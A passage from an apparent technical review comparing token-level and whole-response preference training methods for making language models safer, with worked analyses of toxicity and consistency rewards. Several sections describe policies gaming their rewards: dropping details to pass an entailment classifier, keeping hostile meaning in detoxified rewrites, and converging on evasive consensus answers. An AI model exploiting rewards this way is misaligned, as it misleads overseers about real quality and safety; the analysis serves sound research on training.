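| TIS-DPO, two prompts | 75.9 | 55.9 | 80.1 | 61.8 |
| TIS-DPO, fine-tuned copies | 89.6 | 81.4 | 93.6 | 81.4 |
| TIS-DPO, DPO-trained copies | 96.7 | 92.6 | 98.7 | 92.6 |

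With DPO-trained copies of the model, TIS-DPO raised the share of safe responses by 17 to 36 percentage points over DPO. Helpfulness scores on ordinary instructions, measured by a separate reward model, stayed level or rose slightly, so the gain did not come from refusing everything. GPT-4 rated TIS-DPO's responses better than DPO's in 79% to 85% of comparisons.

The accuracy of the weights seems to matter a lot. TIS-DPO did no better than TDPO when its weights came from two prompts. When Liu and colleagues set every weight to 1 for LLaMA2 on PKU-SafeRLHF, the share of safe responses fell from 96.7% to 74.9%, about the same as DPO. Removing the correction for KL divergence, which TIS-DPO shares with TDPO, lowered the share only to 95.3%. This suggests that the weights account for nearly all of the gain, which fits the small difference between TDPO and DPO in the table.

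However, the equal-weight test removes both the differences in weight between tokens within a response and the imbalance between preferred and rejected responses. Weights can reach 4.48 for preferred tokens but only 1.65 for rejected tokens, so the method can push preferred responses up harder than it pushes rejected ones down. In a separate summarisation experiment, the weighted log-ratios of preferred responses rose during training, whereas under DPO the log-ratios of both responses fell. Some of the safety gain could come from this imbalance and not from finding the right tokens. A control that gave every token its response's average weight would separate the two effects.

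Liu and colleagues also tested random weights, which reduced the share of safe responses to 21%. This is a weak control because they drew the weights from the range −0.5 to 1.5, whereas the real weights are always positive. If the draws were uniform, a quarter of the weights were negative, and training pushed those tokens in the wrong direction.

Some of the published figures also look wrong. For LLaMA2, TDPO and the two-prompt version of TIS-DPO have identical scores on all four automatic measures for both datasets, and differ only in how often GPT-4 preferred them to DPO. On Anthropic-HH, the two stronger versions of TIS-DPO have Llama Guard scores of 81.4% and 92.6% with LLaMA2, and exactly the same scores with Mistral. A match on one measure could be chance, but a whole row of matches is more likely to be a copying error. The gap between DPO and the strongest version is too large for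 a few such errors to explain, but an independent replication would be valuable.

### TBPO on helpfulness and harmlessness prompts

Nguyen and colleagues tested TBPO, their method, which makes one comparison per token position, against DPO, TDPO and TIS-DPO. They trained Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B on UltraFeedback, a general collection of instructions and responses, so the training did not specifically target harmlessness. They then took 200 prompts from Anthropic-HH and had two language models judge whether Llama 3 8B's response to each was better than the one human annotators had preferred in the dataset. The table gives the percentage of wins.

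| Method | Judged by DeepSeek-V3 | Judged by Llama 3 70B |
|---|---|---|
| supervised fine-tuning only | 86.5 | 91.5 |
| DPO | 87.5 | 86.2 |
| TDPO | 90.5 | 90.3 |
| TIS-DPO | 88.0 | 92.3 |
| TBPO-Q | 95.5 | 95.5 |
| TBPO-A | 96.0 | 98.0 |

Both judges ranked the two TBPO variants highest. The differences are small because every model beat the dataset's response on most prompts. According to DeepSeek-V3, TBPO-A won on 192 prompts and TDPO on 181. If the two samples were independent, the standard error of this 5.5-point difference would be about 2.5 points, so the difference is probably not due to chance, though it could be. The judges disagreed about the other methods. Llama 3 70B preferred supervised fine-tuning, which imitates good responses, to DPO, while DeepSeek-V3 put DPO slightly ahead.

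The two judges gave the same verdict 90% of the time, but they would have agreed 84% of the time by chance, because each declared a win in more than 90% of cases. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was only 0.35. Nguyen and colleagues point out that kappa tends to be low when one verdict dominates, but that dominance also makes the raw agreement weak evidence that the judges can recognise the few bad responses.

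Those few responses matter most for safety. The experiment does not score harmlessness separately, so a polite refusal, a more accurate recipe and a less offensive joke would each count as one win. The result therefore supports the claim that TBPO produces preferred responses, but does not show whether the method reduces abuse.

TBPO also beat the other methods on six general benchmarks. With Llama 3 8B, it averaged 70.4 to 70.5, compared with 67.9 for TDPO, 66.8 for TIS-DPO and 66.2 for DPO. Without the correction for the different preceding texts at each position, TBPO still averaged 68.4. With the labels of 10% of the training pairs swapped, its averages fell to between 67.5 and 67.6, slightly below TDPO trained on clean labels. Classifier labels for close pairs can easily be wrong more often than that, so repeating the noise test with toxicity labels would be useful.

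TBPO's advantage over DPO may come partly from averaging over tokens and only partly from comparing them. TBPO's loss averages over token positions, whereas DPO's margin sums log-ratios over the whole response and can grow with length. TBPO's responses were also shorter. Nguyen and colleagues corrected the judges' verdicts for length, which makes it less likely that length biased the results, but this correction does not establish which part of the training objective improved the responses. SimPO would have been an informative baseline because it works on whole responses but averages log-probabilities over tokens.

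### SparsePO when a classifier decides the preference

Christopoulou, Cardenas and colleagues (2024), in *SparsePO*, observe that a few words, such as toxic terms, often decide a preference. Their method therefore multiplies each token's log-ratio and KL divergence by a weight, called a mask, that can be exactly zero. One version, MaPO, computes the mask from the reference model's internal activations. The other, also called SparsePO, learns the mask during training, using either one mask for both the log-ratios and the divergences or a separate mask for each.

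The experiment closest to detoxification trained models to continue film reviews with positive sentiment. GPT-2 large wrote two continuations of each review's opening, and a sentiment classifier labelled the more positive one as preferred. The researchers trained models with each method at many values of β and compared their sentiment rewards at equal KL divergence from the reference model. At moderate divergence, MaPO achieved higher rewards than DPO and about the same as SimPO and one version of TDPO. The learned masks allowed much larger divergences but did not clearly raise the reward, and the shared mask slightly lowered it.

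This comparison is fairer than one at a single setting, because a method can get a higher reward just by moving further from the reference model. It gives modest support to token weighting when a classifier decides the preference. But SimPO, which uses whole responses, was about as good as MaPO, so token weights were not necessary for the improvement over DPO. The sentiment results may not carry over to toxicity, because positive words are common in film reviews, while an insult can be a single rare phrase. Christopoulou and colleagues report no experiment in which a toxicity classifier chose the preferred response.

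The set of tokens that the learned masks select also changes during training. At the start of training on sentiment, the mask for log-ratios excluded about 80% of tokens, but at some settings this share fell to 20% by the end. The researchers suggest that the model first finds the most informative words and then adds others. In a safety method, a mask that limits the update to a few tokens early in training can therefore spread it over most of the response by the end.

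For dialogue, the researchers trained Pythia 1.4B, a small open model, on Anthropic-HH, but tested it on reasoning and instruction-following benchmarks, not on harmlessness. Supervised fine-tuning averaged 7.2 points, the masked methods 6.3 to 6.7, and DPO 5.7. These scores are too low to distinguish the models well, but they suggest that masking loses less general ability than DPO does. The researchers also found that masks excluding 60% to 80% of tokens worked best on these data. They propose that a toxic term may be enough for annotators to reject a response, but this explanation is speculative without a harmlessness score.

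Token selection was less useful where quality depends on the whole text. On HumanEval, a set of programming problems, DPO solved 46.3% of the problems in at least one of 100 attempts, while the masked methods solved 42.1% to 44.5%. On MBPP, the problem set that supplied the training pairs, one version of SparsePO scored 64.8%, compared with 62.4% for DPO. Christopoulou and colleagues note that it is hard to identify individual tokens that make a program work. The same difficulty applies to coherence, because two sentences can contradict each other without either being wrong by itself. In their summarisation experiment, SparsePO improved relevance at a given level of diversity but did worse on a measure that combines diversity with faithfulness to the source.

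### T-REG and the mixed record of token-level baselines

T-REG (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) keeps the DPO loss for the whole response and adds a weak token-level signal. It gives the reference model two prompts, one to rewrite a response to make it better and one to make it worse. The token reward is σ(q) − 0.5, where q is the logarithm of the token's probability under the "better" prompt divided by its probability under the "worse" prompt. A token that is three times as likely under the "better" prompt gets a reward of 0.75 − 0.5 = 0.25, and one that is three times as likely under the "worse" prompt gets −0.25. The extra loss raises the probability of tokens with positive rewards and lowers the probability of the others.

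The researchers trained Llama 3 8B Instruct and Gemma 2 9B with DPO and T-REG, using pairs that a reward model had selected from five responses per prompt. They measured how often the trained models' responses beat those of GPT-4 models. AlpacaEval 2 has 805 instructions and uses GPT-4 Turbo as both the opponent and the judge. On this benchmark, Llama's length-corrected win rate was 47.0% with DPO and 50.8% with T-REG. On the harder Arena-Hard, where the opponent was an older version of GPT-4, its win rate rose from 35.9% with DPO to 40.3% with T-REG. Gemma's gains were smaller, at 1.4 and 1.6 percentage points.

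Several ablations support the combined design. When a loss that raised the probability of every token in the preferred response was added, Llama scored lower than it did with DPO, at 46.0% on AlpacaEval 2 and 32.7% on Arena-Hard. Token rewards from a DPO-trained model did almost as well as T-REG's on AlpacaEval 2 but only slightly better than DPO on Arena-Hard, at 36.9%. Most of the gains disappeared without a weight that reduces the token loss as DPO learns a preference pair.

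These results concern instruction following, and Zhou and colleagues report no safety measure. The rewriting prompts cover helpfulness, correctness, coherence and verbosity but not harm, so a detailed answer to a dangerous request could receive positive token rewards. A safety version of T-REG would need prompts about harm, and the weak results of the two-prompt version of TIS-DPO suggest that such prompts alone may not locate harm accurately enough. T-REG relies on its prompts less than that version of TIS-DPO does, because the pair's label still determines the main loss.

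Zhou and colleagues also tested SePO, which trains only on selected tokens. With Llama, it did slightly better than DPO on AlpacaEval 2 and slightly worse on Arena-Hard. With Gemma, it produced degenerate text despite extensive tuning. Leaving most tokens out of the loss can therefore make a model less fluent, which a toxicity score alone might not reveal.

TDPO and TIS-DPO appear in more than one of these studies, so their results can be compared with DPO's under different conditions.

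| Study and measure | DPO | TDPO | TIS-DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues: safe responses to harmful requests, LLaMA2 trained on Anthropic-HH | 56.7% | 55.9% | 92.6% |
| Nguyen and colleagues: wins on Anthropic-HH prompts, Llama 3 8B, judged by DeepSeek-V3 | 87.5% | 90.5% | 88.0% |
| Zhou and colleagues: length-corrected wins on AlpacaEval 2, Llama 3 8B Instruct | 47.0% | 43.2% to 45.4% | not tested |

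TDPO outperforms DPO in some studies and does worse in others. TIS-DPO's gain over DPO was 36 points in the study that introduced it, but half a point when another team used it as a baseline. The two studies used different measures and different training data, and the data matter because a model trained with TIS-DPO can learn more about safety from pairs labelled for harmlessness than from general instructions. Researchers also tend to tune their own method more carefully than its competitors, so a comparison by a team with no method of its own would be more informative.

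The methods also differ in training time. With the same hardware and batch size, Nguyen and colleagues measured 1 hour 52 minutes for DPO, 2 hours 29 minutes for TDPO, about 2 hours 40 minutes to 2 hours 50 minutes for the TBPO variants, and 5 hours 40 minutes for TIS-DPO, which has to train its two contrasting copies first. None of the comparisons gave DPO three times as much training or data to match TIS-DPO's total training time. TIS-DPO also reduced variety the most in their tests, with the lowest entropy and the greatest similarity among responses to the same prompt.

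### Risk-aware stepwise alignment

With a single preference score, a large gain in helpfulness can compensate for some harm. Constrained methods instead maximise a reward while keeping a separate measure of harm, called the cost, below a limit. Safe RLHF does this using reinforcement learning with separate reward and cost models. SACPO is a simpler method that applies DPO-style training to one objective at a time.

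Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Constrained Language Model Policy Optimization via Risk-aware Stepwise Alignment*, argue that these methods control only the average cost and can therefore overlook rare but severe harm. "Stepwise" refers to stages of training, in which the policy learns first from the reward and then from the safety constraint, not to scoring each step of a response. The method works at the token level by using a risk measure instead of the ordinary average when it estimates the value of what may follow each token.

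One such measure is conditional value at risk, the average cost of the worst x% of outcomes, for a chosen x. Suppose 1% of the continuations after some token have a cost of 10 and the rest have a cost of 0. The average cost is 0.1, which is within a limit of 0.5, but the average over the worst 5% is 2, which exceeds it.

The method applies the risk measure again at every token, which makes it more cautious than a single calculation over whole responses. Suppose a harmful response scores 10 for harm, all others score 0, and the harm requires two unlikely tokens in a row, each with a probability of 1%. The harmful response then occurs once in 10,000 times, and the average over the worst 5% of whole responses is 0.02. Working back token by token instead gives a risk of 2 at the second token and 0.4 at the first, which is 20 times the whole-response figure. This caution is useful against a catastrophic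 answer, but the method could also penalise harmless openings that are very unlikely to lead to harm.

Zhang and colleagues tested the method on text generation and multi-turn conversations. They report high helpfulness, strong safety on several collections of harmful prompts, and significantly fewer rare, severe responses. Measuring these rare responses improves on the other studies, which use win rates that can hide them. However, the method differs from Safe RLHF and SACPO in both how it treats risk and the level at which it applies updates. To find out which difference matters, researchers would need to test the same token-level training with an ordinary average instead of the risk measure, and a whole-response version with the risk measure.

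### GSPO and GRPO on reasoning and code

The best-known comparison of levels in reinforcement learning is between GRPO and GSPO. Both score whole responses in the same way, but GRPO computes and clips probability ratios for each token, while GSPO does so for each response. In the GSPO paper, Zheng and colleagues trained a mixture-of-experts model with 30 billion parameters, about 3 billion of them active for each token, and evaluated it on competition mathematics from AIME 2024 and on the programming benchmarks LiveCodeBench and Codeforces. With the same compute, GSPO reached higher training rewards and benchmark scores than GRPO.

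GRPO also needed a method called Routing Replay to train this model. Routing Replay records the parameter groups that the older policy activated for each token and reuses them when computing the new probabilities. GSPO trained stably without it. GSPO also excluded about a hundred times as many tokens from its updates as GRPO did, yet it learned more from the same samples. The researchers take this as a sign that GRPO's token-level gradients are noisy.

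Their later work on stabilising reinforcement learning weakens the general case against token-level ratios. They trained another mixture-of-experts model of the same size on mathematics with a token-level objective, and training was stable when each batch of samples came from the current policy. When they took several update steps per batch, training remained stable if they combined clipping with Routing Replay. Much of GSPO's advantage may therefore come from its tolerance of outdated samples and changes in routing.

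GSPO's advantage also does not hold for every task. It did worse than GRPO in a 2026 study of multilingual mathematics, which is another reason not to attribute the original ranking to the two algorithms alone.

None of these comparisons used a toxicity or safety reward, so they provide no direct evidence on whether GSPO or GRPO produces safer text. In mathematics, a program can check the final answer, and a more stable algorithm usually gets more answers right. A toxicity classifier is less reliable, so a more stable algorithm may learn the classifier's errors more thoroughly. Detoxification experiments also use short continuations, for which token-level ratios should cause few problems.

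Stability can still help safety training indirectly. If a run collapses, researchers have to stop it early or lower the learning rate, and the resulting policy may retain more of its original toxicity. To test for this effect, researchers should compare GSPO and GRPO, each at its best settings, using human ratings of the final text as well as the reward.

### Safety training with GRPO

*Optimizing Safe and Aligned Language Generation* (2025) used GRPO to train models for several goals at once. A reward model predicted separate scores for qualities such as safety and helpfulness, and training combined them into a single reward. The measured safety and quality scores improved for models with 0.5, 7 and 14 billion parameters. The researchers discuss PPO and DPO as alternatives but did not run them, so the experiment cannot show that GRPO is safer or more efficient than either method.

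Combining the scores also lets high helpfulness offset low safety, which a constraint avoids. Suppose a harmless but unhelpful response scores 1.0 for safety and 0.2 for helpfulness, and a harmful but useful one scores 0.3 and 0.9. With equal weights, both have a total reward of 1.2. If these were the only two responses in the group, GRPO would give both an advantage of zero, so the difference in safety would not affect training. With a slightly higher weight on helpfulness, the harmful response would get the positive advantage. Experiments have to report each model's safety score separately, because the combined reward can rise while safety falls.

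### Groups whose responses all receive the same score

Equal scores are a more general problem for GRPO and GSPO, because both compute advantages relative to the group's average reward. If all the responses to a prompt get the same reward, every advantage is zero. The prompt then contributes nothing to the update apart from any KL penalty.

This happens often when harm is rare and the classifier gives only a yes-or-no verdict. If each response has a probability p of being toxic, the probability that all G responses in a group get the same verdict is

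p^G + (1 − p)^G

With groups of eight, about 10% of groups contain no toxic response when a quarter of the responses are toxic, 92% when 1% are toxic, and 99% when 0.1% are toxic. These groups provide no training signal, so the signal fades as the policy improves, and most of the computation goes into responses that don't help train it. When a group contains one toxic response and seven harmless ones, the toxic response gets an advantage of −2.65, so the few informative groups produce strong updates.

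A score between 0 and 1 rarely produces exact ties, but dividing by the standard deviation can exaggerate tiny differences between scores. Suppose four harmless responses have rewards of 0.951, 0.950, 0.950 and 0.949. Their advantages would be +1.41, 0, 0 and −1.41, the same as for rewards of 0.95, 0.55, 0.55 and 0.15. Once most responses are harmless, the policy may therefore spend much of its training learning the classifier's small errors. Omitting the division would keep small differences small, and researchers could also skip groups whose scores differ by less than the classifier's usual error.

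PPO does not have this problem, because it compares a response's reward with a value model's estimate, which is learned from many prompts. If the estimate is too low, eight harmless responses can all get positive advantages. This may help preserve harmless behaviour, but it depends on the value model's accuracy. DPO needs two responses with different labels, so researchers normally discard ties before training. A comparison between DPO and GRPO should therefore report how many prompts each method learned from.

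Differences in how implementations handle groups whose responses all get the same score can also distort a comparison between GRPO and GSPO. If one implementation replaces these groups with new prompts and the other keeps them, the first gets a larger number of informative samples per update. Any resulting improvement would then appear to come from clipping at the token or sequence level.

### Learning rate, clipping range and response length

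Two methods can change the policy at different speeds even with the same learning rate. TIS-DPO's weights can multiply a token's update by as much as 4.48, and GSPO drops far more tokens than GRPO. If researchers tune the learning rate for one method and reuse it for the other, the difference in toxicity may reflect how far each policy has moved. Comparing toxicity at equal KL divergence, with several learning rates for each method, would reduce this problem. The sentiment experiment by Christopoulou and colleagues shows how to make this kind of comparison by varying β.

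Clipping ranges also need to be tuned separately for each method. GSPO's range has to be much narrower than GRPO's, so using the same range for both would be unfair to one of them. A better comparison would include how much of each batch the clipping excludes and the results for several ranges.

Response length affects both training and measurement. Suppose each 20-token stretch of text has an independent 2% chance of containing an insult. A 400-token response then has a 33% chance of containing at least one, and a 100-token response has a 10% chance. A policy could therefore cut its share of toxic responses by more than two thirds by writing 100 tokens instead of 400. If judges compare responses on overall preference, the longer one might still win because it contains more detail. Safety experiments therefore need to report length alongside toxicity, and to compare responses of similar length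 before attributing a difference to the training method.

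## Experiments with consistency scores as rewards

A policy can lower its toxicity score by generating polite text that is false, off-topic or empty. Some researchers therefore add a reward for consistency, which can mean any of four different measurements.

| Kind of consistency | What the score compares | Usual computation |
|---|---|---|
| support by a source | a summary or answer with the text it is based on | a classifier's probability that the source entails the response |
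| preservation of meaning | a rewrite with the original | cosine similarity between embeddings of the two texts |
| agreement among responses | responses to one prompt, or to paraphrases of it | average similarity over pairs of responses |
| agreement between reasoning and answer | a stated plan with the response that follows it | a rating by another language model |

A source entails a response if someone who trusted the source would conclude that the response is true. An embedding is a list of numbers that represents the meaning of a text, and the cosine similarity of two embeddings is 1 when they point in the same direction.

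Most of these scores need a complete response, because later words can change the meaning of earlier ones. If an article reports that a mayor is staying in office, "The mayor has resigned" contradicts it, but "The mayor has resigned himself to a long inquiry" may not. A score computed after the fourth word would penalise both. Measuring agreement among responses also requires the other responses to be finished, and a judge cannot tell whether a reply carries out a plan until the reply is written. Most of the experiments therefore reward whole responses and let the training algorithm assign credit to individual tokens.

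### Support by a source text

In *Factually Consistent Summarization via Reinforcement Learning with Textual Entailment Feedback*, Roit, Ferret and colleagues (2023) trained T5 models to summarise BBC news articles in one sentence. They used the XSum dataset, where each reference summary is the article's opening sentence, which the dataset's creators removed from the text. An earlier study found that the remaining text supported only about 20% of these references, so a model that imitates them learns to add unsupported facts.

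The reward was the logarithm of the probability, according to an entailment classifier, that the article entails the summary. The model received it at the end token, and a value network helped distribute the credit, as in PPO. The logarithm makes the reward steepest for the worst summaries. Raising the probability from 0.01 to 0.50 adds 3.9 to the reward, while raising it from 0.50 to 0.95 adds only 0.64. One version of the training added a weak KL penalty (equivalent to a β of 0.11), and another added a stronger one (0.25).

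The table gives results for the largest model, which has 11 billion parameters. Three raters judged each of 100 summaries per method, and the other columns cover the full test set.

| Training | Supported, according to the classifier | Supported, according to raters | Salient, according to raters | Summary words that also occur in the article | Length in tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| imitation of all references | 63.9% | 27.3% | 61.6% | 68.9% | 21.7 |
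| imitation of supported references only | 74.5% | 31.3% | 61.3% | 69.2% | 20.7 |
| entailment reward, stronger KL penalty | 83.2% | 39.0% | 70.6% | 72.1% | 20.1 |
| entailment reward, weak KL penalty | 94.7% | 56.6% | 78.0% | 75.0% | 17.7 |

The classifier put support 37 to 44 percentage points higher than the raters, who were told to reject a summary for any slight deviation. But support improved by about the same amount on both measures from the first row to the last, 31 points for the classifier and 29 for the raters. The reward therefore produced a real gain in support, although the classifier's figure of 94.7% greatly overstates how reliable the summaries are.

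The large model did not copy sentences from the source, although that is the easiest way to earn an entailment reward. It used more of the article's vocabulary, but the measure of copied passage length rose only from 0.79 to 0.98, which is about one word. It more often gained reward by omitting information. Roit and colleagues examined 60 summaries for which the classifier's verdict had changed during training, mostly from unsupported to supported. In 27, the policy had dropped a detail, such as the suspected crime in a report of an arrest, and in 13 it had replaced a detail with something broader.

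The raters found the large model's summaries more salient as well as shorter, so omission did not hurt them. The smallest model, with 220 million parameters, exploited the reward much more and wrote summaries half as long as the references. All three model sizes used the same training settings, so tuning each one separately might have prevented this.

The classifier's errors limited the gain. The raters rejected 39 of the best policy's 100 summaries by majority vote. In 28 of these, the fault was a small invented detail, such as a name, number or job title that was not in the article. The classifier had accepted most of these 28, and training cannot remove errors that the reward does not penalise. Roit and colleagues mention scorers that generate questions from a summary and answer them from the source. These scorers could penalise the specific words at fault, but they are much slower to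 run.

Entailment is also independent of safety. If an article quotes a slur, it supports a summary that repeats the slur.

### Preserving meaning while removing toxicity

The rewriting experiment in *Text Detoxification* is the most direct combination of a toxicity score with a consistency score. For each toxic sentence, the policy wrote four rewrites, and GRPO compared them by the reward

λ × (probability that the rewrite is non-toxic) + (similarity to the original)

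GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, so only the ratio of the two weights matters. Setting λ to 1 is the same as giving each score a weight of 0.5, and setting it to 5, as in the final model, is the same as using weights of 0.83 and 0.17.

The researchers first fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on a fifth of the ParaDetox collection, which pairs about 11,000 toxic sentences with human-written rewrites. They then trained the model with GRPO, using only the toxic sentences. They evaluated it on 671 other sentences with a different toxicity classifier and similarity model from those in the reward, which reduces the risk that the results merely reflect the reward's errors.

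| Source of the rewrites | Judged non-toxic | Similarity to the original | Judged grammatical |
|---|---|---|---|
| people | 95.5% | 77.3 | 88.2% |
| fine-tuning on all the pairs | 86.1% | 83.1 | 93.1% |
| GRPO, λ = 1 | 92.9% | 84.5 | 85.5% |
| GRPO, λ = 5 | 96.0% | 82.4 | 88.4% |
| GRPO, λ = 7 | 95.2% | 82.6 | 85.8% |

Compared with ordinary fine-tuning, GRPO with λ = 5 produced many more non-toxic rewrites with little loss of similarity, but fewer rewrites were grammatical. The reward had no term for grammar. Raising λ from 1 to 5 reduced both toxicity and similarity, as expected. Raising it to 7 did not reduce toxicity further, and the researchers suggest that the classifier in the reward was too lenient to detect the remaining toxicity. This is possible, but the last two rows differ by only five sentences, which could be due to chance.

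The reward can favour a rewrite that keeps the toxic meaning. An example is the sentence "Those idiots next door should be thrown out of the country" with three possible rewrites, whose scores are invented but plausible.

| Rewrite | Non-toxic probability | Similarity | Reward at λ = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| an exact copy | 0.05 | 1.00 | 1.25 |
| "The people next door should be removed from the country" | 0.95 | 0.90 | 5.65 |
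| "I wish the people next door were quieter" | 0.95 | 0.60 | 5.35 |

Copying the original text gets a low reward because the toxicity classifier detects the insult. The second rewrite gets the highest reward because it removes the rude word and keeps the hostile demand. A larger λ would not help, since the classifier gives the last two rewrites the same score. The task is part of the problem, because the model was instructed to remove discrimination and threats while preserving the original viewpoint and emotional tone. No rewrite can do both when the viewpoint itself is harmful.

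The experiment did not measure how often this happened. The researchers say the policy handles implicit toxicity poorly and blame a lack of such examples in the training data, but all the evaluation was automatic, and toxicity classifiers often miss hostility that contains no abusive words. Results on a second, noisier test set suggest that similarity and safety can conflict. The policy's rewrites had a similarity of 83.3, and 71.0% of them were non-toxic, while the test set's reference rewrites had a similarity of only 44.9, but 97.1% were non-toxic.

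The human rewrites in the first test collection show another weakness of the similarity score. They were the least similar to the originals, so the paper's combined measure ranks them below the model's. Either people changed the sentences more than they needed to, or the score penalises changes that a careful editor would make.

### Agreement among responses

Agreement between answers can serve as a reward even when nobody knows the right answer. *Improving Consistency in Retrieval Augmented Systems With Group Similarity Rewards* (2025) applies this reward to systems that answer questions from documents they retrieve. Such systems often change their answer when a user rephrases the question, partly because the new wording retrieves different documents.

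Paraphrased-set GRPO generates four answers to each of six paraphrases of a question. Each answer's reward is its average word overlap with answers to the other paraphrases. Comparing all of these would take 480 calculations per question, so the researchers compared each answer with only three others, reducing the total to 72. They measured overlap with BLEU during training and then asked a larger language model whether pairs of answers conveyed the same information.

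An ablation with Qwen 2.5 3B on short factual questions separates the effect of agreement from that of known answers.

| Reward | Answers that exactly match the correct one | Agreement across paraphrases |
|---|---|---|
| no training | 42.0% | 73.0% |
| agreement only | 51.5% | 79.0% |
| accuracy only | 54.0% | 75.0% |
| both | 60.0% | 81.8% |

Rewarding agreement alone improved accuracy almost as much as training on the correct answers. The researchers suggest that correct answers are easier to reproduce than invented ones, because different wordings and documents lead to the same fact but to different guesses.

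For longer answers, they trained Llama 3.1 8B on agreement alone, with a small KL penalty. On ELI5, a collection of open-ended questions, agreement rose from 62.8% to 72.7%, and accuracy, as judged by a language model, rose from 74% to 78%. On Natural Questions, agreement rose from 53.2% to 59.3%, but accuracy fell from 61% to 59%. Most of the accuracy figures are whole percentages, which suggests about 100 test questions. If so, accuracy changed by only four questions on ELI5 and two on Natural Questions.

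The obvious way to exploit this reward is to give the same wrong or evasive answer every time. *Improving Consistency in Retrieval Augmented Systems With Group Similarity Rewards* acknowledges that some answers can become consistently wrong but does not report how many. The accuracy figures make a widespread collapse into such answers unlikely. The researchers also warn that the agreement reward keeps rising as the KL penalty weakens, and recommend choosing the penalty by judged accuracy on separate questions.

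Word overlap is a poor measure of such problems. A model fine-tuned on the reference answers to Natural Questions had a higher word overlap across paraphrases than the model trained for agreement (37.1 versus 22.8). But the judge rated the fine-tuned model's answers as agreeing in content in only 36.2% of cases, and only 22% of them as correct. Replacing BLEU with BERTScore, which compares embeddings, left the trained model's agreement in content about the same and allowed more varied wording, but used 37% more GPU power.

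In *Consensus Group Relative Policy Optimization for Text Generation*, Ichihara, Jinnai and colleagues (2026) reward agreement among several responses to the same prompt. They train a model to imitate a computationally intensive procedure that samples many candidates, computes each one's average similarity to the set and returns the one with the highest average. They measure similarity with BLEURT, a learned metric of how close two sentences are in meaning. After training, the model needs to generate only one response.

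In translation from English into three languages, the average score on COMET, a quality measure that was not part of the reward, rose from 0.616 to 0.719, compared with 0.711 for the sampling procedure. A control with random rewards reached 0.638, so about a fifth of the gain may have been unrelated to agreement. On XSum, the overlap of Llama 3 8B's summaries with the references rose from 0.362 to 0.410. This gain is hard to interpret because Roit and colleagues' raters found only 23.6% of the reference summaries fully supported, and a summary can move closer to an unsupported reference by adding the same kind of unsupported detail.

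The third task was answering Japanese multiple-choice questions about social bias. Accuracy rose from 26.8% to 34.4% for Mistral 7B and from 42.6% to 49.0% for Llama 3 8B. Rewards from the model's own judgement produced smaller gains, to 27.4% and 46.0%. If each question has three options, as in the English benchmark the test is based on, Mistral went from below chance to about chance. These results concern choosing an unbiased answer, which is different from writing text without abuse.

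Rewarding consensus can also reinforce an evasive answer. Suppose a policy samples eight responses to a question. Four are the same sentence, "It depends on many factors", and the other four are useful but different from each other. If identical responses have a similarity of 1 and all other pairs have a similarity of 0.3, each evasive response has an average similarity of 0.65 to the group, including itself, and each useful one has an average of 0.39. GRPO then gives the evasive responses an advantage of +1 and the useful ones −1. If the repeated sentence were an insult, training would reinforce the insult. Once all eight responses are identical, every advantage is zero, so the reward provides no gradient away from that state.

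Ichihara and colleagues trained without a KL penalty, and most of the models they tried on XSum kept or improved their scores. The two smallest, with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters, clearly got worse. The paper lists the similarity measure and the quality of the candidates as limitations, because training can pass the faults of either on to the policy. It includes no human evaluation or toxicity measurements.

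Neither experiment tests whether rewarding agreement makes refusals more reliable. If a policy refuses a dangerous request in five of six wordings, the reward should encourage it to refuse the sixth too. If it complies in five and refuses the sixth, the same reward should make that refusal less likely.

### Agreement between stated reasoning and the response

A model that writes out a plan tends to follow it, but can still depart from it. *MOCC-R1* (Zheng, Xie and colleagues, 2026) studies this in counselling. Its model takes the transcript and video frames of a session, describes the client's state, names a counselling principle and a planned action, and then writes the counsellor's next response.

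During training, a language model judged whether the conversation supported the description and plan, and whether the response carried out the plan. It chose one of four labels for each, worth 1.0, 0.6, 0.3 or 0. The consistency score is the lower of the two values, so a good plan cannot make up for a response that ignores it. For example, a plan rated 1.0 with an execution rated 0.3 scores 0.3, whereas an average would give 0.65.

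The full reward is

safety × quality × (0.5 + 0.5 × consistency)

Safety is 1 if the response passes every safety check and 0 otherwise. Quality is a weighted average of format, similarity to the real counsellor's response, variety and empathy, with similarity weighted at 0.70. The consistency factor lies between 0.5 and 1, so poor consistency can at most halve the reward.

Two copies of an 8-billion-parameter model started from the same fine-tuned checkpoint and trained with GRPO on the same data. Their training differed only in whether the reward included the consistency term.

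| Measure | Without the consistency term | With it |
|---|---|---|
| inconsistent outputs | 43.3% | 11.8% |
| plans that the conversation supports | 84.8% | 95.8% |
| responses that carry out the plan | 59.9% | 89.0% |
| responses that pass the safety checks | 99.6% | 99.8% |

These ratings came from a different language model than the one used in the reward. A clinical psychologist and two graduate students also compared the two models on 300 test cases. For consistency, they preferred the consistency-trained model in 75.7% of comparisons and the other model in 11.7%. For helpfulness, they preferred the consistency-trained model in 67.2% and the other in 10.3%. The helpfulness result makes it less likely that the consistency-trained model had only learned to get high scores from the automatic judge.

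The safety results are much less informative. At a pass rate of 99.6%, about 98% of groups of four responses would contain no failure, so the safety factor would rarely affect training. The experiment shows that a consistency reward can work alongside a safety check without a visible loss of safety, but it does not test what happens when many responses are unsafe.

A policy could also satisfy the consistency judge by choosing plans that are easy to carry out. In the paper's example, a client has denied that drinking causes problems at work or with friends. The trained model plans to reflect this back and does so, which is consistent but adds nothing. The real counsellor asked whether the client had given up any important activities because of alcohol. The quality term limits this behaviour, and on average the trained model's responses were closer to the counsellors' than the comparison model's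 were, but the paper does not measure how ambitious the plans were.

Zheng, Xie and colleagues also caution that the written plan may not be the reasoning that produced the response. The score therefore measures agreement between the text of the plan and the text of the response. A user who read the plan to learn why the model gave that response could still be misled.

### Combining safety with consistency

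How researchers combine the two scores can matter as much as the scores themselves. Suppose response A scores 0.95 for safety and 0.30 for consistency, and response B scores 0.70 for safety and 0.90 for consistency.

| Rule | A | B | Preferred |
|---|---|---|---|
| equal weights | 0.625 | 0.80 | B |
| weight of 0.8 on safety, 0.2 on consistency | 0.82 | 0.74 | A |
| product of the scores | 0.285 | 0.63 | B |
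| safety gate at 0.8 | passes | rejected | A |

With a weighted sum, the preference changes when the weight on safety reaches about 0.71. As with helpfulness, a large enough difference in consistency can outweigh a difference in safety unless safety has all the weight. Multiplying the scores does not prevent this, but a gate does, because a response below the safety threshold gets no reward however consistent it is.

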